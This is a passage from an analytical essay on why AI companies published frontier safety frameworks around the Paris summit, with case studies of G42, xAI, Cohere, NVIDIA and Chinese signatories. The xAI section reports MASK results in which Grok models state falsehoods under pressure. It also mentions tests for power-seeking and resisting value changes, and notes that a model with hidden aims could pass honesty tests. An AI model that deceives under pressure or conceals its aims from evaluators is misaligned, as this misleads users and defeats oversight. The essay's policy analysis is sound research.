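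| 6 February 2025 | G42 publishes its framework | 0 |
| 10 February 2025 | The Paris summit opens | 4 days after |

G42 planned to use several tests, including LAB-Bench for biology and Cybench and eyeballvul for hacking. Researchers released LAB-Bench and eyeballvul in July 2024 and Cybench in August, so G42 and its advisers must have written or revised the passage listing them at least two months after the Seoul summit. They could have added it to an older draft, though, and the release dates don't show when the organisations first spoke.

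G42's preparations by publication day are mixed evidence of whether it published its framework to meet a deadline. That day it also launched a public leaderboard measuring AI models' risks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, built on a set of safety tests at its subsidiary Inception. That work must have begun earlier. But G42 set aside the first six months of its plan for carrying out the framework to set up governance structures, basic security and definitions of capabilities. A company with no deadline might have done more of this before publishing.

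When Microsoft and G42 announced their deal five weeks before Seoul, they emphasised responsible AI but mentioned neither METR nor SaferAI. The companies would have had some reason to mention either organisation if it had already been helping G42, although a business announcement can easily leave out an adviser. On this evidence, contact seems slightly more likely to have begun after Seoul than before. A dated contract or first draft would settle the question.

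### American chips and Microsoft's investment

The American government was putting pressure on G42 before the Seoul summit. In 2023 G42 reached an understanding with the US Commerce Department to reduce its presence in China, according to a Bloomberg report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft invests $1.5B in UAE-based AI company G42* (2024). Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42* reports that late that year G42 said it was cutting ties with Chinese technology firms because of American concerns that they could give China access to advanced US technology.

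Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. The investment reportedly required negotiation with the Biden administration, and SiliconANGLE says G42 agreed to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from its AI systems. The White House later said it liked the deal because of Huawei's removal, according to *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (Lim, 2024).

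Microsoft (2024) said the deal also included a binding agreement, drawn up in close consultation with both governments, to apply "world-class best practices" to the secure and responsible development of AI. The companies' joint press release, PR Newswire's *Microsoft Invests $1.5 Billion in Abu Dhabi's G42 to Accelerate AI Development* (2024), mentions a commitment to "world-leading standards in AI safety and security". G42 had therefore made a binding promise about AI safety five weeks before it made a voluntary one in Seoul, so the Seoul pledge added little in principle, and signing it was an easy way to reassure Washington.

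G42's links to the UAE government may have added to the pressure. The Associated Press's *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024) reported that the UAE's national security adviser oversees the company. When G42 announced its framework, it cited the Bletchley Declaration as well as the Seoul pledge. Governments, including the UAE's, had signed that declaration, so G42 seems to have been presenting the framework partly as a national achievement.

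In January 2025 the American rules became stricter. The Commerce Department's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued on 13 January, would have capped exports of advanced chips to most countries, including the UAE. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it. G42 published its framework while the rule was still in force and its future was uncertain.

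A company in that position had a strong reason to appear to be a safe destination for chips, and parts of the framework would have helped. At the second security level, G42 promised to limit model access to approved locations. At the higher levels, it aimed to prevent state-backed theft of the model. In the press release, G42 also named as existing partners Microsoft, NVIDIA, AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm, which are all American and mostly chip companies.

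But the export rule doesn't explain the date well. It did not require a frontier safety framework and had no deadline in early February. If the rule had prompted the framework, G42 would also have had only twenty-four days to write it with two outside organisations and get it approved. The Microsoft deal explains the date even less well, because it came almost ten months earlier and set no public deadline for a framework. G42 has not mentioned access to chips as a motive in any of its public statements about the framework. American pressure may well have made G42 more willing to sign the Seoul pledge and to write the framework carefully, but the Paris deadline explains much better why it came out that week.

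The Technology Innovation Institute, which is also in Abu Dhabi and under the same government, signed the same pledge on the same day as G42 but has never published a framework that METR counts. The pledge alone was therefore not enough to produce a framework. G42 also had money from Microsoft, with conditions attached, and help from METR and SaferAI. One comparison can't show which of these made the difference, especially since the two organisations differ in other ways.

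Microsoft's stake in G42 also means that calculations treating the two companies' February publications as separate decisions may overstate how many companies chose the date independently. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board as part of the deal, and Microsoft published its own framework two days after G42 did. However, the two frameworks don't look like versions of one draft, because Microsoft grades each capability from low to critical, while G42 ties each threshold to a numbered level of safeguards.

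### What would have happened without each cause

One way to judge a cause is to imagine removing it and leaving everything else in place. The results for G42 are guesses, but the evidence makes some guesses better than others:

| Cause removed | What G42 would probably have published | When |
|---|---|---|
| The Seoul pledge and its deadline | A policy on security and responsible AI to satisfy Microsoft and the two governments, possibly without thresholds and possibly kept private | When its partners wanted it |
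| METR and SaferAI | A thinner framework put together from the pledge and other companies' documents, or nothing | Close to the Paris summit, if at all |
| The Microsoft deal and the need for American chips | Much the same framework if G42 had still signed the pledge, and probably nothing if it had not | Close to the Paris summit, if at all |

The deadline is the main reason G42 published in the week before Paris. SaferAI is probably the main reason for the governance board and the yearly outside audits. G42 seems to have needed both to publish a detailed framework on time, so that result can't be attributed to just one of them.

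Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that G42's chance of publishing a detailed framework by the deadline was 60% with both the pledge and the advisers, 15% with the pledge alone, 5% with the advisers alone and 1% with neither. Removing the pledge lowers the chance to 5%, so the pledge seems to account for 55/60, or 92%, of the result. Removing the advisers lowers it to 15%, so they seem to account for 45/60, or 75%, which brings the total to 167%.

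Adding the causes one at a time doesn't help, because the order changes the answer:

| Order | Added by the pledge | Added by the advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge first, then advisers | 14 points | 45 points |
| Advisers first, then pledge | 55 points | 4 points |

The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed averaging over all possible orders, which here gives the pledge 34.5 points and the advisers 24.5. This is a reasonable convention for sharing credit fairly, but it adds no information about what happened in Abu Dhabi.

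The odds used for companies such as Amazon compare pressure and conviction as alternative explanations. They are a poor fit for G42, which could have wanted help because it had a deadline and then come to believe in some of what its advisers proposed.

A funder deciding whether to pay for advice like SaferAI's needs to know only how much the advice adds in the circumstances that actually hold. In the invented numbers, it adds 45 points with a pledge in place and 4 without one. The 4-point figure assumes that G42 would hardly have listened before it made a pledge. If METR or SaferAI in fact persuaded G42 before May 2024, 4 points is much too low, and they deserve some of the credit given here to the pledge.

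## xAI: one developer, five dates

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and G42 differ in many ways besides their deadlines, which limits what comparing them can show. xAI, which makes the Grok models, allows a comparison within one company. Elon Musk founded it in 2023 and has controlled it throughout, and its best-known safety adviser was there from the start, but its deadlines kept changing. If persuasion drove its frameworks, their publication dates should have little to do with summits and laws.

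| Date | What xAI did | Nearest outside date |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 | Published a draft framework | The Paris summit opened the same day |
| 10 May 2025 | Missed its own date for an updated version | None |
| 20 August 2025 | Published a finished framework | EU duties for general-purpose models began 18 days earlier |
| 30 December 2025 | Revised and renamed the framework | California's law took effect 2 days later |
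| 30 June 2026 | Put a largely rewritten version into effect | EU enforcement powers began about a month later |

### An adviser from the start

Few late adopters had people near the top who seemed as convinced of AI's dangers as those at xAI. When xAI introduced itself in July 2023, it named Dan Hendrycks as an adviser, and he was still advising it two years later. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that had just organised a public statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Musk has also warned about AI for years and has called it more dangerous than nuclear weapons (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*).

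The February draft shows Hendrycks's influence. He co-wrote at least two of the tests it lists, according to the references in xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025). The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical laboratory skills, and MASK measures whether a model lies under pressure. The paper introducing MASK came out in March 2025 and the one introducing the virology test in April, so whoever wrote the draft knew about both tests before the public did.

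This is good evidence that the safety community shaped the draft's content, but it doesn't explain why xAI published when it did. Hendrycks had been advising the company for almost 19 months by then. The two tests may not have been ready much earlier, but the draft also listed WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge that had been public since March 2024. xAI could have published a framework based on WMDP any time after that.

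### A draft that exempted existing models

Unlike Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, xAI didn't cite the Seoul pledge in its framework, so the case that the pledge prompted the draft rests on the draft's date and how unfinished it was.

xAI (2025) marked every page "DRAFT" and left most of the thresholds as placeholders. The limit for the virology test, for example, was "X% (e.g. 15%)". xAI admitted that its plans for preventing loss of control were not fully developed, and promised an updated version within three months.

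The draft applied only to future models "not currently in development". xAI later disclosed that Grok 3, Grok 4, Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast had begun training around September 2024. Read literally, the draft exempted all four. The first model on xAI's list that the draft could have covered is Grok 4.1, which began training in May 2025. The shared September date may refer to a base model that several of the four used, but even then the draft placed no limits on Grok 3, which xAI released a week after publishing it.

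xAI honestly labelled the document a draft, and parts of it went beyond what the pledge required. It proposed testing whether models valued gaining power or resisted changes to their values, and suggested numerical limits for both. A company that wanted only to publish something by the deadline might well write such a document, but so might a small team that took these dangers seriously and ran out of time.

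xAI (2025) revised the document ten days later. The one material change allowed Grok to answer otherwise restricted requests if the information was already easy to find, for instance through an internet search. The promise of an update within three months stayed.

### The missed date and the August framework

xAI published the update on 20 August, 102 days after its own May deadline, or 92 days after if the deadline is counted from the second draft. No government had asked for an update in May, and no summit or legal deadline fell in that month.

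Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for The Midas Project, instead counts a six-month delay from the Paris deadline, arguing that the draft was largely placeholders. On that view, xAI also missed the outside deadline. At the very least, the Paris deadline prompted xAI to publish a document on time, but not a finished framework.

xAI (2025) extended the August framework to its existing models and set two firm limits. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate on MASK had to be below 1 in 2. The company also identified five steps in making biological or chemical weapons with which its models should not help. It credited experts at SecureBio, RAND, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium and the US standards agency NIST with helping to choose them. SecureBio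 works on preventing catastrophic pandemics, so contact with safety researchers again affected what xAI wrote.

Other passages became weaker. In February xAI wrote that it "would immediately notify" law enforcement agencies of an imminent threat, but in August it wrote that it "may notify" them if it thought this was warranted. It dropped a statement that safeguards were adequate only if a model's scores stayed within the thresholds, and a promise to have internal and external teams attack the safeguards. It also dropped the tests for power-seeking and the example limits on dangerous knowledge and hacking.

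Those example limits would have been awkward to keep. The scores below come from the Grok Code Fast 1 card and from xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), published in September:

| Test | Example limit in the February draft | Grok Code Fast 1 | Grok 4 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15% | 28.7% | 54.5% |
| WMDP, biology | 65% | 72.0% | 85.2% |
| BioLP-bench (finding errors in laboratory protocols) | 20% | 19.9% | 39.0% |
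| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 30% | 22.5% | 30.0% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 50% | 62.1% | 81.4% |

The comparison is rough because xAI measured these abilities with safeguards removed, whereas the February limits may have been meant for models with safeguards on. According to the draft, GPT-4 already scored 82.2% on the biology questions, so a 65% limit makes little sense for a model without safeguards. But xAI could have clarified the limits in August, and it removed them instead.

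### The honesty threshold

MASK has 1,000 questions that pressure a model to state something false. In one, the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The testers also ask the model neutrally to find out what it believes. xAI counts the model as dishonest on a question if it has a consistent belief and contradicts that belief under pressure.

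On 26 August, six days after setting the 50% limit, xAI published the model card for Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI said it had "quietly released" the model the week before under the codename sonic, so people were using it at about the time the framework came out.

xAI gave two reasons for the score in the model card. It thought its safety training might be partly responsible, because that training taught the model to answer any request without clear intent to do something prohibited. It also argued that the result raised no serious concerns because the model was for coding and few people would use it as a general assistant. Yet on the first page of the same card, xAI acknowledged that people could use it as a general-purpose chat model. It didn't mention the 50% limit.

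Zach Stein-Perlman, who had predicted the rush of frameworks before Paris, pointed out in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that the limit had no exception for particular uses. Gallagher adds that loss of control is arguably a greater danger in a coding agent, which can take actions, than in a chatbot. xAI had a possible defence, because it had written at the end of the framework that the expected benefits of some releases might outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark. But xAI didn't invoke this clause for Grok Code Fast 1, and a limit that the company can waive in this way hardly restrains it.

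The next model, Grok 4 Fast, scored 47% when it reasoned before answering and 63% when it didn't, so only one of its two modes was over the limit. Adding an instruction to be truthful cut the rates to 21% and 54%, but xAI reported that the prompt it actually used contained no explicit instruction against deception. A month earlier, xAI had written in its framework that it directly instructed its models not to deceive users. Gallagher reports a rate of 49% for Grok 4.1 Thinking, just under the limit.

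Stein-Perlman thinks MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of people losing control of a model, since a model with hidden aims could behave honestly in tests. If he is right, exceeding the threshold did little harm. But xAI had chosen both the test and a lenient threshold, and within days it released a model that failed.

xAI didn't report whether its models met the other limit, so it is harder to judge whether the company followed through. About a week after the framework appeared, Stein-Perlman found that Grok 4 still answered a direct request for instructions on making sarin, a nerve agent. It refused when he tried again later, so xAI seems to have improved the filters after publication.

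### California in December, Europe in June

xAI (2025) renamed the document its Frontier AI Framework on 30 December and stated that it complied with California's new law, which requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The new name is the law's own term. xAI also adopted the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, which starts at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Its earlier versions had focused on events causing more than 100 deaths or the same amount of damage.

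Most of the text was the same as in August. One sentence about laboratory protocols had a footnote and page number from the August version in the middle of it, which suggests that someone copied the old file without reading the result closely. xAI added some detail on audits, security and reviews before wide internal use of a model. It repeated its plan to add more thresholds but had added none in the four months since August. The legal deadline explains this version's date, its title and most of its changes.

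The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 follows European rules instead. xAI (2026) credits the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice in footnotes for both its terminology and its list of risks, and doesn't mention California's law. The list has four areas where earlier versions had two:

| Version | Models covered | Main risks | Numerical limits | Law or code cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
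| February 2025 drafts | Future models only | Malicious use, loss of control | Placeholders and examples | None |
| August 2025 | Current and future models | Malicious use, loss of control | Two | None |
| December 2025 | Current and future models | Malicious use, loss of control | The same two | California's law |
| June 2026 | Frontier models | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation | None | EU code |

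xAI had announced on 31 July 2025 that it would sign the code's safety chapter, three weeks before it published the August framework. That framework shows no trace of the code, and neither does the December one. xAI brought its text into line only when the European Commission was about to gain the power to fine companies that break the rules. The June version is therefore most likely a response to enforcement rather than to the signature. Its content supports this better than its date does, because 30 June was not a deadline under either law and xAI may simply have finished a routine review.

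The June promises are broader and harder to check. xAI now commits to develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and to carry out a full assessment at least once a year. It had not previously made a general promise about development. But xAI has removed both numerical limits and the names of the tests, and it refers to "risk tiers" without defining them. A developer legally required to follow its own framework has a reason to leave out limits it might exceed.

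The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, dropped xAI from fourth place to seventh in July 2026 and gave it a failing grade, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The new version of xAI's framework was only a week old by then, so the grade may mostly reflect the company's earlier conduct.

### Staff, scandal and stronger models

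Staff changes don't explain the dates well. xAI's *Trust & Safety* page states that the company actively hires safety researchers, but in September 2025 Stein-Perlman thought it had only a few. The staff changes that became public around the framework dates were mostly departures. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, left a week before the August framework to start a fund supporting AI safety research. CNN reported in January 2026 that three members of the small safety team had recently announced they were leaving. If a newly hired advocate had been behind the December version, it would probably also contain more new ideas.

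xAI may have missed its own date simply because its team was small. It was preparing to release Grok 4 in July, and the people who would have updated the framework may have been busy testing the model. But xAI still published something for Paris and for California, so it seems to have put outside dates ahead of its own when staff were short, as even organisations that believe in their frameworks sometimes do.

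The Grok 4 controversy is a stronger rival explanation for the August date. Nolan reported on 17 July that xAI had released the model without a system card, the safety report that leading developers usually publish. Researchers at other companies criticised the release, and some critics noted that the framework update was overdue. Hendrycks replied publicly that xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, though the company hadn't published the results. On 20 August, xAI published the finished framework and its first model card.

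xAI answered the critics directly in the card, while the August framework didn't mention Europe. The controversy may therefore have done more than the EU code to prompt xAI to publish the August version. If so, its publication is some evidence that xAI responds to outside pressure, but poor evidence that it responds to deadlines.

Growing capability gave xAI a good reason to want a framework earlier than it published one. An early version of the Grok 4 card cited the UK AI Security Institute as finding that, without safeguards, the model posed a plausible risk of helping a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon. According to Stein-Perlman, xAI removed that passage a day or two after publication without announcing it. A company that wrote its framework because of this danger would have wanted it in place before the release on 9 July, but xAI published its framework six weeks after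 the release. Capability therefore explains the new filters in the August framework better than the date of publication.

### How much one company can show

xAI's record favours pressure, though five dates are too few to settle the matter. Suppose xAI was bound to miss one of them badly and was equally likely to miss any: its own date in May, Paris, the start of the EU duties, California's law or the start of EU enforcement. The chance that it would miss its own is 1 in 5. Dates alone would leave plenty of room for coincidence.

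Under the illustrative odds used earlier, there is a 79% chance that a company that published in the last eight days before Paris and then neglected its framework acted under pressure, or 66% if convinced companies are often disorganised. xAI's late update puts it in that group. If a company under pressure is also twice as likely as a convinced one to release a model that breaks the company's own limit, the figures rise to 89% and 79%. The factor of two is a guess, and the true increase is probably smaller, because a disorganised company might well both neglect its framework and release such a model.

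Hendrycks's role makes it more likely that someone had persuaded xAI. His tests gave the draft some of its substance, and the one limit that xAI visibly broke was based on one of them. The safety community seems to have had enough access to shape the text, but too little influence to make xAI finish it on time or follow it.

Another outside deadline will soon test whether xAI responds mainly to pressure. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that xAI signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls in September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies then agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and lists SpaceX, now xAI's owner, among them. If xAI responds mainly to pressure, it should name an auditor by then, but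 a company acting from conviction would probably do the same. How much the auditor may examine and whether xAI acts on the findings will be more useful evidence.

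## Signatories that published thin documents or none

xAI published something for Paris and again for California, even though it missed a date it had set itself. Eight other organisations that signed the Seoul pledge have never published a framework that METR counts. If the deadline was what made companies publish, it failed with eight signatories out of twenty, and an explanation based on pressure has to account for Mistral and IBM as well as Amazon and Meta.

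### The eight that are missing

In December 2025, METR named six signatories that had published no framework. It described IBM and Samsung separately because each had published something close to a framework.

| Signatory | Home | Signed | What it had published | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | France | May 2024 | Nothing | June 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | May 2024 | Nothing | June 2026 |
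| Inflection AI | United States | May 2024 | Nothing | December 2025 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | May 2024 | Nothing | December 2025 |
| IBM | United States | May 2024 | A summary of its existing AI governance | December 2025 |
| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | May 2024 | A safety framework for on-device AI | December 2025 |
| 01.AI | China | February 2025 | Nothing | December 2025 |
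| MiniMax | China | February 2025 | Nothing | December 2025 |

The June 2026 evidence comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine leading developers. The best later evidence on the other six is indirect. Zhu's September 2026 study still covered the same twelve frameworks, so these six have probably published nothing that would count.

Samsung's framework covers models that run on phones or similar devices. These models are small, so the framework can suit Samsung's products and still leave out the severe risks the pledge was about. IBM described practices it already had. Either company may have thought this was enough.

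01.AI and MiniMax signed on Friday 7 February 2025, and their promised frameworks were due the following Monday. Neither company can have expected to write one in three days, but by the start of September 2026 they had had almost 19 months.

None of the six original signatories that missed the deadline has published a framework since. This looks like evidence against persuasion as the reason companies published, because the arguments for having a framework were as good in March 2025 as in January. If those arguments had been persuading companies, a few of the six should have published late.

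But we should have expected few frameworks from the six signatories that missed the deadline. Thirteen of the original sixteen signatories had no framework when they signed, and only Naver published one in the 258 days before Meta did, a rate of one publication in 3,123 company-days. At that rate, the six would have published about 6 × 567 / 3,123 = 1.1 frameworks between the summit and the start of September 2026. The chance of none is e^(−1.1), or about one in three, so their silence is weak evidence.

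### Zhipu's two answers

The record is contradictory on whether Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has a published framework. In the November 2025 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute listed the company's framework as published, with implementation in progress. A month later, METR listed Zhipu among the companies without a framework.

The November entry seems to have come from Zhipu itself. In a survey that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published in July, Zhipu chose "Published & Implementation in progress" from a menu of answers about its framework, and the November entry has almost the same wording. When Zhipu answered the question again for the 2026 index, it chose "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". The institute's own entry for 2026 matches that answer.

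METR was therefore right, unless Zhipu published a framework and later withdrew it, and there is no sign of that. The first answer may have referred to an internal document. In the same survey, Zhipu said it had an internal plan for keeping very advanced AI under control but preferred not to release it because its models had not reached that level. That summer xAI also described its framework as published, though it had released only a draft, so these survey answers are poor evidence of publication.

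Zhipu fits the persuasion explanation poorly because its chief executive, Zhang Peng, appears more worried than most AI company leaders, yet Zhipu, unlike xAI, has no framework. In October 2025 Zhang signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. According to the Future of Life Institute, no leader of the other eight companies in its index signed. Zhipu also answered the institute's 2026 survey, which xAI did not.

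This is only one case, and signing a statement is much easier for an executive than writing rules that could delay a product. Zhang also signed eight months after the Paris summit, so his views may have changed after the deadline. Even so, if a leader's beliefs were enough to produce a framework, Zhipu should have one by now.

### Cohere published without being convinced

Cohere did the opposite. It published a framework in which it explained why it did not accept the main idea behind the others.

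Cohere (2025) announced its Secure AI Frontier Model Framework on 11 February, the second day of the Paris summit, and linked it to several industry commitments, including the Seoul pledge. Judging from its place on METR's list, the file may have gone online a few days earlier. If Cohere first published it on the announcement date, it was a day late. Either way, it belongs with the other documents published around the deadline.

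In the announcement, Cohere wrote, "We are not focused on speculative risks". In the framework, Cohere (2025) described how other developers set thresholds for dangers such as help with nuclear weapons or models that copy themselves, but it did not adopt this approach. It argued that research on these dangers was immature. For instance, it said that studies of biological risk looked at access to information but ignored the other steps an attacker would need to take, and did not systematically compare language models with the internet.

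Cohere concentrated on harms to its business customers and the people they deal with. Its example of a likely and severe harm is a model summarising job applications in a discriminatory way. It rated malicious use of a model to write malware as unlikely in a business setting, though potentially very severe.

Cohere uses what it calls a "bright line" instead of capability thresholds. It considers a model acceptable if tests show no significant regressions from the versions already on sale. This rule is reasonable for catching faults in an update, but it doesn't guard against the dangers that most frameworks address, because those come from a model getting better. A new model that knew far more about pathogens than the last one would pass if it was no worse on any of Cohere's tests.

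Cohere thanked researchers at the Centre for Democracy and Technology and the Ada Lovelace Institute for reviewing its framework. Both organisations work mainly on how technology affects rights and society, so they belong to a different community from METR's. Cohere may have chosen reviewers who already shared its priorities.

Cohere rejected the safety community's arguments in print, which nearly rules them out as its reason for publishing. Marketing is a more plausible alternative to the pledge, since Cohere sells to banks, hospitals and governments, and much of the document would reassure their security departments. But Cohere could have published sales material in any month, and it had no obvious commercial reason to publish during the summit.

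### NVIDIA and the models it was not building

NVIDIA signed the pledge on 7 February 2025, and METR (2025) had listed its framework by March. NVIDIA comes last on METR's running list, which is only roughly in order of publication, so the company probably published between mid-February and the end of March. NVIDIA has since issued a version marked as applicable from August 2025, the month EU duties for general-purpose models began.

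That version of *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) stated that NVIDIA had no frontier models in development. It defined a frontier model narrowly, as one that exceeds the abilities of the most advanced models in existence, so a model that only equalled a rival's best would not qualify.

The document mostly explains how NVIDIA assesses all its AI products, from software that counts stock in shops to systems for cars. Staff first give a product a grade from 1 to 5, depending on its use, its range of abilities and how independently it acts. A frontier model would get a 5, and a committee would have to approve its risk assessment. They then score each hazard:

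Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency can be at most 4 and each of the other terms at most 2, which gives a maximum score of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Simkin and colleagues give an example in which the risk of a model spreading disinformation scores 49, then falls to 5 with prompt filters, rate limits and watermarks. The formula cannot produce 49, because the values they allow give no scores between 48 and 64, so the example was probably invented for illustration.

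NVIDIA listed cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction among the hazards of frontier models, but it set no capability level in either area that would require stronger safeguards. This is presumably why METR counts NVIDIA, along with Cohere and Naver, as having no capability thresholds.

Simkin and colleagues cited work by SaferAI and the Frontier Model Forum, so someone at NVIDIA had read what the safety community and rival developers had written. They used this work to support a process that NVIDIA largely had already. Adapting an existing process takes much less time than writing a framework from scratch, which would explain how NVIDIA could publish within seven weeks of signing.

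### A watchdog's grades

The Midas Project's Seoul Commitment Tracker, published on the day the summit opened, graded the sixteen original signatories. It judged each company's written policy and, where there was evidence, how far the company had carried it out. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-. Six organisations got an F, and ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise, according to the press release in the Journal of Cyber Policy. The Midas Project also found all the companies' risk thresholds vague and incomplete, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft.

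The press release does not name the six companies that received an F, but METR's list also has six original signatories without a framework. If those six are among the ten that fell short, then four companies, including Meta and xAI, published frameworks but did not do everything they had promised.

The tracker's author thought compliance and quality were much worse than he had hoped. Many supporters of frameworks had expected a race to the top, in which companies would compete on safety to attract staff and win public trust. He saw little urgency or rigour, and thought the policies differed mainly in how vague they were. He asked readers not to take the grades too seriously, since they were one person's opinionated view.

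The grades give a rough test of how much embarrassment matters by itself. A company with an F could have improved its grade by publishing almost anything about severe risks. None of the six did, including Mistral, which the Midas Project singled out. Perhaps too few people read the tracker for a bad grade to hurt. But if public criticism after the deadline moved none of them, it is harder to argue that fear of such criticism was the only reason Amazon or Microsoft published before the deadline. Those two companies probably had other reasons to take a promise to governments seriously, such as wanting to be believed the next time they made one.

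### Where the publishers differ

Home country divides the two groups better than anything else:

| Home | Signatories | Published | Did not publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 | IBM, Inflection |
| Canada | 1 | Cohere | None |
| South Korea | 2 | Naver | Samsung |
| United Arab Emirates | 2 | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| France | 1 | None | Mistral |
| China | 3 | None | Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI |

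Exposure to American and British opinion may explain this. The critics who tracked which companies had published were mostly in those two countries, as were the lawmakers most likely to notice a broken promise and the journalists most likely to write about it. G42 also fits this explanation, because it needed American chips. Zhipu had much less to gain from publishing. In January 2025, weeks before the deadline, the US government put it on the list of companies that cannot buy American technology without a licence, and a safety framework was very unlikely to get it removed.

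IBM does not fit this pattern, because it is American, well known and dependent on its reputation with governments and large companies, yet it published only a summary of existing practice. Being close to a summit does not seem to matter much either, since Mistral was the only signatory from France, which hosted the Paris meeting, and it did not publish a framework. The Future of Life Institute found that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI and sometimes dismiss them. That is a natural reason not to publish, but Cohere published a framework despite its own doubts.

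The deadline explanation also becomes circular if the only evidence that some companies felt less pressure is that they failed to publish. Avoiding this requires a separate measure of pressure. Dependence on American suppliers or customers might serve, but nobody has measured it for all twenty signatories.

Company size doesn't explain which signatories published thin documents or none. Samsung and IBM are among the largest signatories, and Magic, a start-up, published before it signed.

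Distance from the most capable models is a slightly better explanation for thin or missing frameworks. Inflection had lost its chief executive and most of its staff to Microsoft two months before it signed, so it may have had no frontier model to write about. IBM and Samsung were not competing to build the most powerful models either. But Naver, G42 and Cohere weren't competing to build them either, and they still published frameworks. So did NVIDIA, whose framework said it was not building such a model. Distance from the frontier therefore gave companies an excuse that only some of them used. The excuse is also weaker now for Zhipu, because CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, has compared one of Zhipu's recent models, GLM-5.2, with frontier models from the United States and China.

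The effect of contact with the safety community is harder to judge. METR helped Amazon and G42, and Dan Hendrycks advised xAI. All six companies that had joined the Frontier Model Forum by May 2024 have published frameworks. Much less is known about who advised the non-publishers, partly because companies usually thank their advisers in the framework. A company that has decided to publish also has more reason to seek advice, so the pattern would look much the same whether contact led to frameworks or plans for a framework led to contact.

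### Chinese companies with and without a promise

In China, unlike the other countries, signatories can be compared with two leading developers that never signed, DeepSeek and Alibaba. At least Alibaba knew what it was declining. According to MLex, it or its affiliates had invested in both Zhipu and MiniMax, which signed.

None of the three Chinese signatories has published a framework, nor have DeepSeek and Alibaba, which did not sign the pledge. Signing made no visible difference. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gave Zhipu, a signatory, an overall score of 0.88 and Alibaba 0.87, on a scale where an A is worth 4. Both got a D- for their safety frameworks, and the institute attributed both companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation.

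One reason may be that Chinese developers expect to deal privately with their regulator and so have less use for a public document. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, Zhipu said it had a written policy of notifying a regulator if tests showed that a model's risk was unacceptable. OpenAI and xAI, which both had public frameworks, said they had no written requirement to notify anyone outside the company.

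The Chinese government also issued its own guidance, a national AI Safety Governance Framework, in September 2024, midway through the Seoul signatories' nine months. A second version followed a year later. Companies helped to draft it under the guidance of China's internet regulator, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) see in the second version a growing concern about the abuse of open models and about loss of control. Western frameworks also cover these dangers, but in China the state set them out for the whole industry. A developer in Beijing might well think that its own framework would add little, or that it would be unwise to get ahead of the regulator.

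In December 2024, Chinese companies including DeepSeek and Alibaba also signed domestic safety commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance of China. These covered subjects such as safety testing and transparency, but had no equivalent of the Paris deadline. No frameworks followed, which fits the deadline explanation but would also be expected if the companies were not being asked for frameworks.

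Lack of interest in severe risks is a weaker explanation. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the emergence of the China AI Safety and Development Association as a pivotal moment for the country's governance of frontier AI. China has a community of people who worry about these risks, and the chief executive of Zhipu seems to be one of them. That community has not produced a framework at any company, whether or not the company signed a pledge.

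### How far twenty companies can go

Ten of the twelve North American signatories have published a framework, compared with two of the eight from elsewhere. If region made no difference, a gap at least this large in North America's favour would arise by chance about 1.5% of the time.

Four of those companies are no test of the pledge, however. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Magic had all published before they signed. Without them, six of eight North American signatories published and two of eight others did. The chance of a split like that is

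[C(8,6) × C(8,2) + C(8,7) × C(8,1) + C(8,8) × C(8,0)] / C(16,8) = 849 / 12,870 ≈ 6.6%

That figure is less suggestive because region is not the only difference anyone has looked at. There are at least five candidates: home government, exposure to American and British opinion, size, distance from the frontier, and contact with safety researchers. If none of the five mattered and they were independent, the chance that at least one would produce a result this striking is 1 − (1 − 0.066)^5, or about 29%.

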